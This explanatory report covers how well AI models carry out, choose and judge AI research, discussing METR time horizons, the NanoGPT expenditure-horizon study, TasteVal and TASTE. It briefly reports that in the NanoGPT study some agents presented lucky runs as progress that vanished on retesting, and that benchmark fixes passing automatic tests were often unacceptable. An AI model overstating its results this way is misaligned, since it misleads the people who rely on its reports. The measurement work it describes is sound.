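# Whether AI models can manage and forecast their own research, and how much of AI's value is automated labour

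## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces better AI models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines it to include both research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now give a growing share of this work to agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor, usually with little human input between steps. This raises the question of whether the strongest models could manage AI research and predict how fast it will progress. It also bears on an older question of whether AI's economic value comes mainly from speeding up research or from doing ordinary paid work.

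The heads of all three companies have tended to emphasise research over automated labour when describing AI's value. "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked of curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more moderate. He accepted that AI might spread throughout the economy as the transistor did, but still expected its effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else".

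Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett collected these statements in March 2025 to dispute them. Their article for the research group Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, argues that AI will create more value through broad automation, which means doing paid work across the whole economy, most of which is not research. They estimate that R&D explains only about a fifth of past growth in American output per hour, and they argue that companies capture little of the value of their discoveries. They also think a researcher's whole job takes so many different abilities that an AI able to do it could do most other jobs too.

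Erdil and Barnett agree with the executives that an AI that automated all R&D would add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth, even if it did nothing else. But they deny that research would be the best use of such an AI, since it could also do everyone else's work.

The software feedback loop links the question of AI's research ability to the question of its economic value. In this loop, AI improves AI software, which then does more research, without any increase in the stock of chips. If AI can run AI research well enough to start such a loop, the case for research as the main source of AI's value gets much stronger.

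### Four abilities

The question "Can AI do research?" is too broad to test. Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. Someone could ask an agent to train twenty small models on different mixtures of worked examples and report the error rate of each. The agent would then be carrying out a set task, and the person who set it would already have done some of the hard thinking.

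Researchers first have to choose what to try. Somebody had to suspect the training data rather than the model's design, and choose an experiment that could show which was responsible. Researchers call this skill research taste. It consists of picking problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

Outcome prediction means estimating, before the twenty models are trained, which mixture will perform best and by how much. Chan and colleagues mention a version in which an AI system must predict which of two research ideas will score better on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

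A progress forecast is an estimate of how capable AI will be, or how fast research will go, months or years ahead.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the next. An agent can run a badly chosen experiment flawlessly. Predicting results well helps with choosing experiments, but it isn't enough, because an experiment whose result everyone can foresee is rarely worth the computing time. Forecasting progress also requires accounting for chip supply, budgets and the number of people and agents at work, which matter little to the outcome of a single training run.

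Forecasting progress also requires a way to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for general model ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains that this works because scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even across subjects. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score has climbed almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before.

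A model can score high on the ECI without being a competent employee. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November 2026, but according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work. A forecaster could therefore predict ECI scores correctly and still misjudge how much research the models will be able to do.

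### What a manager does that an assistant does not

A research assistant mainly needs to be able to carry out set tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term "automated research intern" for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. In September 2026, by its own measurements, OpenAI reached its goal of building one. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

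Managing research requires still more, because a manager is responsible for work that others do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides AI R&D into execution, review and decision-making. Execution is the assistant's work, such as writing code and preparing data. Review means checking other agents' plans and results, and watching for harmful behaviour. Decision-making includes both setting direction and authorisation. Setting direction means deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as a large training run or the release of a model.

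A manager with ten proposals and enough chips for three has to choose which three to run, stop one partway through if it isn't working, and decide whether a surprisingly good result is real before using it in the next model. Each of these decisions depends on predicting what an experiment will show, and the schedule depends on forecasting progress.

Pistillo and colleagues judge that decision-making is the part of the work companies have handed over least. OpenAI similarly reports that its people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in everyday programming. In about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while the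 agent made most of the decisions about how to do it.

If people make the decisions at a company, that does not prove that models would manage badly. The company might keep people in charge because the models choose poorly, because it does not trust them, or out of habit. A company in a hurry might also give an agent authority without evidence that it chooses well. Only a test of the models' choices can show how well they manage, because a record of who decides cannot distinguish between these cases.

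### The tasks that make up AI R&D

Measuring how much of AI R&D has been automated requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each. Its entries are far too vague for AI research. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed under it is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

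Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, gives a finer list of over sixty tasks in six phases. They split a task in two wherever they thought AI might take over its parts at very different times, and they divided tasks that call for taste more finely because people disagree about those. OpenAI has since used the six phases to classify how its own researchers use agents.

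| Phase | What it covers | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing which experiment to run next |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Turning an idea into a specification that an engineer can build from |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for an experiment |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong |
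| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out what an experiment's results mean |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the main findings |

Denain, Kwon and Ho rate every task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally useful for looking something up or polishing a write-up. At 2, it assists, speeding up parts of the task while a human directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, it collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction while the human makes the decisions and combines the results. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

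Anthropic has graded its own AI R&D on this scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, as of August 2026, Claude models led 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic derived these shares from internal records such as Slack messages, so they depend on how the company interpreted those records.

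Overall shares like these don't show which kinds of task AI leads. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, gives a clearer breakdown. Nine of the model's developers rated how automated 11 categories of their own work were, on a separate scale from 1 to 5. Automation was highest, at level 4, in running and monitoring experiments and in deployment engineering. It was lowest, at level 2, in designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm, and no developer rated either above 3. The other seven categories came out at 3. Nine people judging one project is thin evidence, and a 4 on their scale may not equal a 4 on Epoch AI's. But the pattern matches what AI researchers had expected. All eight researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 thought engineering tasks would drive the automation of R&D over the following five years.

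The 0 to 5 scale can mislead when read as a measure of management. At level 4 the AI still starts from somebody's request. A 4 for monitoring a training run means an agent keeps the run healthy, while a 4 for choosing the next experiment would mean an agent does most of the choosing. The second is a far bigger step towards running a laboratory, but an average over sixty tasks gives the two equal weight.

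Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. They also doubt that every task on it will need to be automated. For example, AI systems doing research might never need to write each other memos if they have other ways to communicate. A list drawn from human work would also miss any progress that future systems make in ways that do not resemble human research.

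### The same code at an AI company and at a bank

Much of the confusion over AI's value comes from failing to distinguish AI R&D, R&D in all other fields (general R&D), and all other paid work. Amodei's claims about biology and Hassabis's claims about energy concern general R&D, while the software feedback loop concerns only AI R&D. Evidence about one kind of R&D does not carry over to the other, partly because the work differs so much. AI research happens largely on computers, whereas medical scientists also handle toxic materials and prepare tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists and guessed that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six.

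The line between research and other work is harder to see, since the labour on either side can be identical. Suppose an AI model at an AI company writes two hundred lines of code to train and compare several small models, while another copy of it writes two hundred lines at a bank to match card payments to accounts. The skill is the same, and the price may be too. The bank's code is ordinary work, done to get payments matched. The AI company's code is AI R&D because its purpose is to find something out, and what the company learns can go into its next model and from there into every copy it sells.

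Whether work counts as R&D depends on its purpose, not on which company does it. Code that the AI company's model writes for a billing page is ordinary work too. If the bank's model helps invent a new method of detecting fraud, that is R&D, but it is AI R&D only if the method improves AI itself. A statistic that gives only the amount of code AI has written doesn't show what the code was for.

Each kind of value also adds to the other. Suppose research done by agents yields a better model, and the bank pays for that model to match its payments. The sale is revenue from ordinary work, but the research improved what was sold. Crediting the whole sum to research and then again to automation would count it twice.

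### The economic terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. According to the figures Erdil and Barnett use, it grew by about 1.9% a year in the United States from 1988 to 2022, so an hour of work produced nearly twice as much in 2022 as in 1988.

Capital deepening, which means more equipment, buildings and software per worker, accounts for about half of the growth in American labour productivity over those years. A baker who gets a second oven, for example, can bake more loaves an hour without learning anything new.

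Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If a baker gets more loaves from the same oven in the same hours, TFP has gone up. TFP rose by around 0.8% a year. Economists calculate it as a remainder, so it includes gains from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods as well as from R&D. A rise in TFP therefore does not prove that research caused it.

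The elasticity of output is the percentage rise in output when one input rises by 1%. For labour in the American economy it is around 0.6, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6% if everything else stays the same.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, if labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to machines, firms raise their ratio of labour to machines by only about 7%. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however much of the other is added, while at 1 or above there is no such limit. For example, if two inputs start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.7, the formula economists normally use implies that increasing one without limit while the other stays fixed raises output at most about fivefold.

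In AI R&D, the two inputs would be research effort, by humans or AI, and computing power for experiments. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of how easily one can replace the other.

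## Tests of carrying out a research task that people have set

The best-known measure of how well AI models carry out set tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models independently of the companies that build them. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

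Most of the tasks behind these figures are general software work, and only some resemble AI R&D. How much the figures show about research depends on how METR builds the measure.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks.

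Suppose four people try to repair a faulty program. Three finish, taking two, four and eight hours, and the fourth gives up. METR would exclude the failed attempt and record the task's length as four hours, the geometric mean of the other three times (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8).

Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

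p = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

Here h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so p is one half.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the tasks in METR's original paper. At that value, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For a model with a four-hour horizon, the formula gives these chances of success:

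| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer. Halving a task's length improves the odds of success by a factor of 1.8, so it takes about 2.3 halvings to go from even odds to four to one, which is an 80% chance. A 50% horizon of four hours therefore corresponds to an 80% horizon of 48 minutes.

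The gap is even wider for some models. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. It could solve some long tasks but failed a fair number of short ones.

Running the agent again after a failure helps less than one might expect. METR examined how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, so rerunning it would still have left about a third of the tasks unfinished.

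A 27-hour horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a model works on it. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

### The figures for November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Growth was slower from 2019 through 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

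METR has struggled to write long tasks as fast as models learn to do them. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Three weeks later it added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed how long those would take people, and was testing a model that could already do nearly everything in the set. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

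The November report adds tasks that would take people far longer, and the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The report also compares models directly with people, and on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested. This comparison helps readers interpret a 50% success rate, because people fail these tasks too.

The exact horizons remain uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in the time people take to complete the tasks. If METR's figures for those times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by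 28 to 47%.

The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version. If METR misjudges the length of all its tasks by the same factor, every model's horizon is off by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than its figures indicate.

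### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and usually an automatic check for success, but much real work has neither. In March 2026 METR asked maintainers of several software projects to review fixes agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bugs in public code. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. METR concludes that taking benchmark scores at face value can overstate how useful agents are when nobody gives them feedback.

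The automatic checks also make such tasks easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a company has a model attempt a problem many times and strengthens whatever led to success, which requires a quick way to recognise success. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have focused this kind of training, and cautioned that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The gains in programming help AI R&D, much of which is programming, but they are a poor guide to how fast models are improving at the parts of research that nobody can score automatically.

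In October 2026, OpenAI estimated from records of its own research that agents working on their own succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The comparison is rough, but those rates imply a 50% horizon of two to three hours on real work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these to argue that forecasters who extend METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

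Some of the gap may come from whose hours each organisation counts. METR's contractors start out knowing nothing about the project, and METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in their normal job. A task that takes a contractor 27 hours might take far less time for an employee who knows the code. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so Naam is probably right that the headline figure is a bad estimate of how much research a laboratory can hand over to them today.

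Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading. It states that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, and it expects horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. To assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR examined confidential evidence at the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

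### Making training code faster

Some tests use tasks taken directly from AI R&D. Anthropic has repeatedly given its models the code that trains a small language model and asked them to make it run faster. Its model made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

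The models have clearly surpassed what a person could do in a working day, but the result doesn't show by how much. Nobody has reported how long a person would need to reach 52 times. It might take weeks of small improvements, or one good idea might produce most of the gain. METR (2026) notes that many tests with a continuous score share this weakness, because they compare agents with people at only one level of human effort.

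Results also depend on how well optimised the starting code is. Code that nobody has tried hard to improve can contain a lot of waste, and an agent that knows the standard tricks can remove it quickly. Leading laboratories have already optimised the code they use to train their main models. In July 2026, METR (2026) warned that agents might find good solutions to "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods at the frontier.

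### What a dollar buys

Time horizons also leave out cost. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the cost of running agents rises faster than their horizons, part of the trend reflects higher spending. Redwood Research disputes that this is happening. It estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what human labour would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. Its estimate covers only the cost of running the model, but AI R&D also needs computing power for experiments.

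METR's July study proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, which can include all of these costs. An agent and a human expert work on the same problem with the same budget. Agents have tended to make more progress than people at small budgets and less at large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two make equal progress.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR (2026) had argued in April that such contests are good evidence about AI R&D, because training a language model is real AI R&D and the public record lets anyone compare agents' contributions with people's. Ideas from the contest have also proved useful elsewhere, such as Muon, a training method that one participant first developed for NanoGPT and that has since spread widely.

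The study gave every agent the same problem and the same starting code, the contest's 78th record, which was set in March 2026 and trains the model in 85.56 seconds. To estimate the cost of human effort, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind past contributions and got roughly similar results.

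METR ran six agents and spent more than $10,000 on optimisation runs. The two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but they had picked out lucky runs, and their final code was no faster than their starting code when METR retested it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, of about 1% and 1.5% according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

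The best agents gave better value than human experts up to roughly $3,000 of spending. By $10,000 they were well behind, because that much human labour, at METR's rate, would produce an improvement of about 4%.

METR explains this pattern by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches may clear them faster and more cheaply than a person could, but then it has nothing left to pick. Paying for a second run doesn't help much, because the second agent reaches the same branches. People pick more slowly but can keep climbing to higher branches.

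The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because their costs included experiments, while the $2,500 for people covers only labour. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, since the agents had constant access to expensive hardware and probably ran experiments inefficiently. But cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much. People could achieve a gain of 1.5% for about $3,750 of labour, so an agent whose gains stop at 1.5% cannot have an expenditure horizon above that amount, even if its experiments are free.

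METR's estimate of human costs is much less certain. If a 1% improvement costs people $5,000, the agents' gains are worth twice as much as METR estimated. Such an error would change the dollar figures, but METR expects the ranking of the models to stay the same. The contest also involves training runs far smaller than those at the frontier, and METR could not tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the problem. The study did not test people and agents working together, who might do better than either alone.

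The study also predates the current generation of models. Kinniment and colleagues' finding that models usually match or beat skilled humans on optimisation tasks suggests that newer ones would do better. It doesn't prove that they would beat the NanoGPT contributors, who were competing on code that others had already improved dozens of times. The difference between a 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's exercise and a 1.5% gain on NanoGPT shows how much results depend on the starting point.

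If agents improve enough, they will make more progress than a person at any budget, and the two curves will no longer cross. METR thinks that reaching this point across all of frontier AI R&D would count as automated AI R&D by many definitions. But the measure applies only to work with a number to improve, and METR acknowledges that many parts of AI R&D have none.

### Delegating a task and choosing one

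A high score on any of these tests is good evidence that a laboratory can delegate similar tasks, as long as it can check the results, but much weaker evidence that the model could have chosen the task. A model that makes Anthropic's training code 52 times faster might be unable to predict whether the laboratory would gain more by improving its data.

The NanoGPT agents had more freedom, since they decided which changes to try. But each training run took less than two minutes, so a bad idea wasted little time. Someone choosing between experiments that each take a week doesn't have time to try everything, which is why TasteVal, a test of research taste, measures how well models use a limited amount of computing power.

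METR's November report includes a task with no obvious number to improve. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which meant deciding what was worth measuring. Its researchers judged the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but models have not yet shown that they can be trusted to choose a laboratory's evaluations.

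## Tests of choosing experiments and judging their results

Most tests of AI R&D require models to both think of good experiments and write the code to run them, so a low score might reflect poor ideas or good ideas implemented badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two skills by having models choose the experiments while another agent did all the coding. It compared 20 models with human experts working under the same conditions.

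TasteVal measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results once it has been given a problem. It covers only part of research taste because it doesn't test whether the model can find a problem worth solving.

### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn wrote from scratch and keep secret so that no model can learn the answers in training. The tasks include choosing training data for a language model, adapting an existing model, and making a model resist prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Every task has a continuous score, and the best possible score is far above what the experts reached.

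Jaffe and Sherburn published one task that they left out of the test. The participant gets about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts high-quality text in each language, and every language counts equally. The pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. It might be better to include less Zulu and filter the other languages more carefully. Only experiments can show which approach is better, and the participant doesn't have enough computing time to try everything.

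Each run repeats the same steps:

1. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. It cannot write or run the code.
2. A second agent, called the Coder, writes the code and runs the experiment on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.
3. The Coder reports the results, without interpreting them or suggesting what to do next.
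4. The Researcher draws its conclusions and designs the next experiment.

The run ends when the experiments have used 40 hours of the chip's time, or after 120 hours in total. Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so a model can plan at length between experiments.

Other models check the messages that pass between the two agents. One rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, because the Coder would then supply some of the research taste. Another rejects reports that contain research advice. The Researcher sees its scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from a separate set it never sees.

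For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field. The experts then directed the same Coder with the same budget, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. This standard is demanding because it compares a model's typical run with the best attempt from about three people.

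### The compute multiplier

If the best expert uses all 40 hours and a model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40 divided by 20, or 2. If a model finishes below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead, so a model that needs 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 10 has a multiplier of 10 divided by 40, or 0.25.

Participants ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean that a laboratory could manage with half as many chips. More chips would let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but more time allows more rounds of learning from one result before designing the next.

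Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task and averaged the multipliers. Comparing a model directly with the experts reveals little if the model is far weaker or stronger than they are, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared such models with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5 instead and converted the result.

### Faster progress to similar scores

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3. It typically needed less than half as much experimental computing time as the best expert. Its runs cost $282 each on average, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert's run, which included a salary of $119 an hour.

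| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Of these six models, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure.

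Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14 months. The final score, which ignores how quickly a model reached it, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 and shows no significant acceleration.

Both trends can be true because improvements usually get harder to find as a run goes on. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the hours double, from 0.8 after 10 hours to 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that stays 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 in 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its compute multiplier is 2. But after 40 hours it scores 1.1, only 10% above the expert. A model that stays 0.2 ahead has a multiplier of 4 and finishes at 1.2. Each doubling of the multiplier adds only 0.1 to the final score.

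The real results follow a similar pattern. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier nearly tripled while the final score rose by about 13%.

The faster trend is more relevant to a laboratory that wants results of the usual standard sooner. If that trend continues and applies to frontier research, very powerful AI also arrives earlier in some growth models. But the slower trend is more relevant if a laboratory hopes for much better results than people could get from the same experiments.

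### Invention, luck and hidden scores

To see how original the models' methods were, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 sort 540 final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published components, "modified" ones make a structural change to a published component, and "invented" ones contain a component that is new to the literature. Fable classed none of the 540 as invented, and it also found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

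The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% were composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified. The result therefore isn't evidence that people are more inventive than models. It may just mean that skilfully combining known methods works well with 40 hours on one chip. But TasteVal provides no evidence that models can invent methods, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new methods.

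Models were also worse than experts at telling real improvements from luck. Training the same model twice with different random settings gives slightly different scores, so a small gain may be due to chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made the same kind of mistake in METR's NanoGPT study.

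More thinking might help models judge their results. Jaffe and Sherburn kept Opus 5 working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, although the uncertainty interval includes zero, and the runs cost 53% more.

TasteVal is also easier than frontier research because participants can quickly find out how good a solution is. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher knew there was a score but never saw it or learned how to calculate it. The compute multiplier roughly halved, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Opus 4.5, though with so few tasks neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the results don't show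 whether people would have coped better than the models without them.

Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the training data for testing, and the resulting scores often predicted the real scores poorly. Deciding what to measure is therefore also a research skill, but the standard version of TasteVal largely removes the need for it.

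### Choosing the next step in a real investigation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of judgement in a setting closer to everyday research. The test used sessions in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a direction that led the work off course before it recovered. It showed various models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

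Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures do not show that Mythos Preview had better judgement overall than Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic checked this by repeating the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases. Assuming Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons when the researcher took a detour and 20% when the researcher chose well, it would beat the researcher overall only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. Anthropic doesn't report how common detours are, but such a high proportion seems unlikely.

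The judge had the results of the researcher's choice, but could only guess how the models' suggestions would have turned out, because nobody carried them out. The judge was also a Claude model evaluating other Claude models.

The comparison between models is more reliable because they all faced the same moments. But with 129 cases, chance alone could move each percentage by eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

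### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise promising proposals for AI safety research. It scores models by whether they agree with experienced researchers. TASTE is separate from TasteVal.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. At first the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

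Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs with a clear favourite, although one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels.

The model has to predict which proposal the researcher preferred. Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, with 60% at full effort and 48% at low effort. Almost all the others scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

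Commenters objected that the comparison was uneven because the researchers who produced the labels had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models had not. Before these discussions, researchers did little better than chance at predicting each other's preferences. A fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals, not that they do worse than any individual researcher.

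A model could in principle make up for the lack of a colleague by thinking longer. Longer thinking clearly helped Fable 5, but most other models gained little from it. Commenters also doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough time and information to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web.

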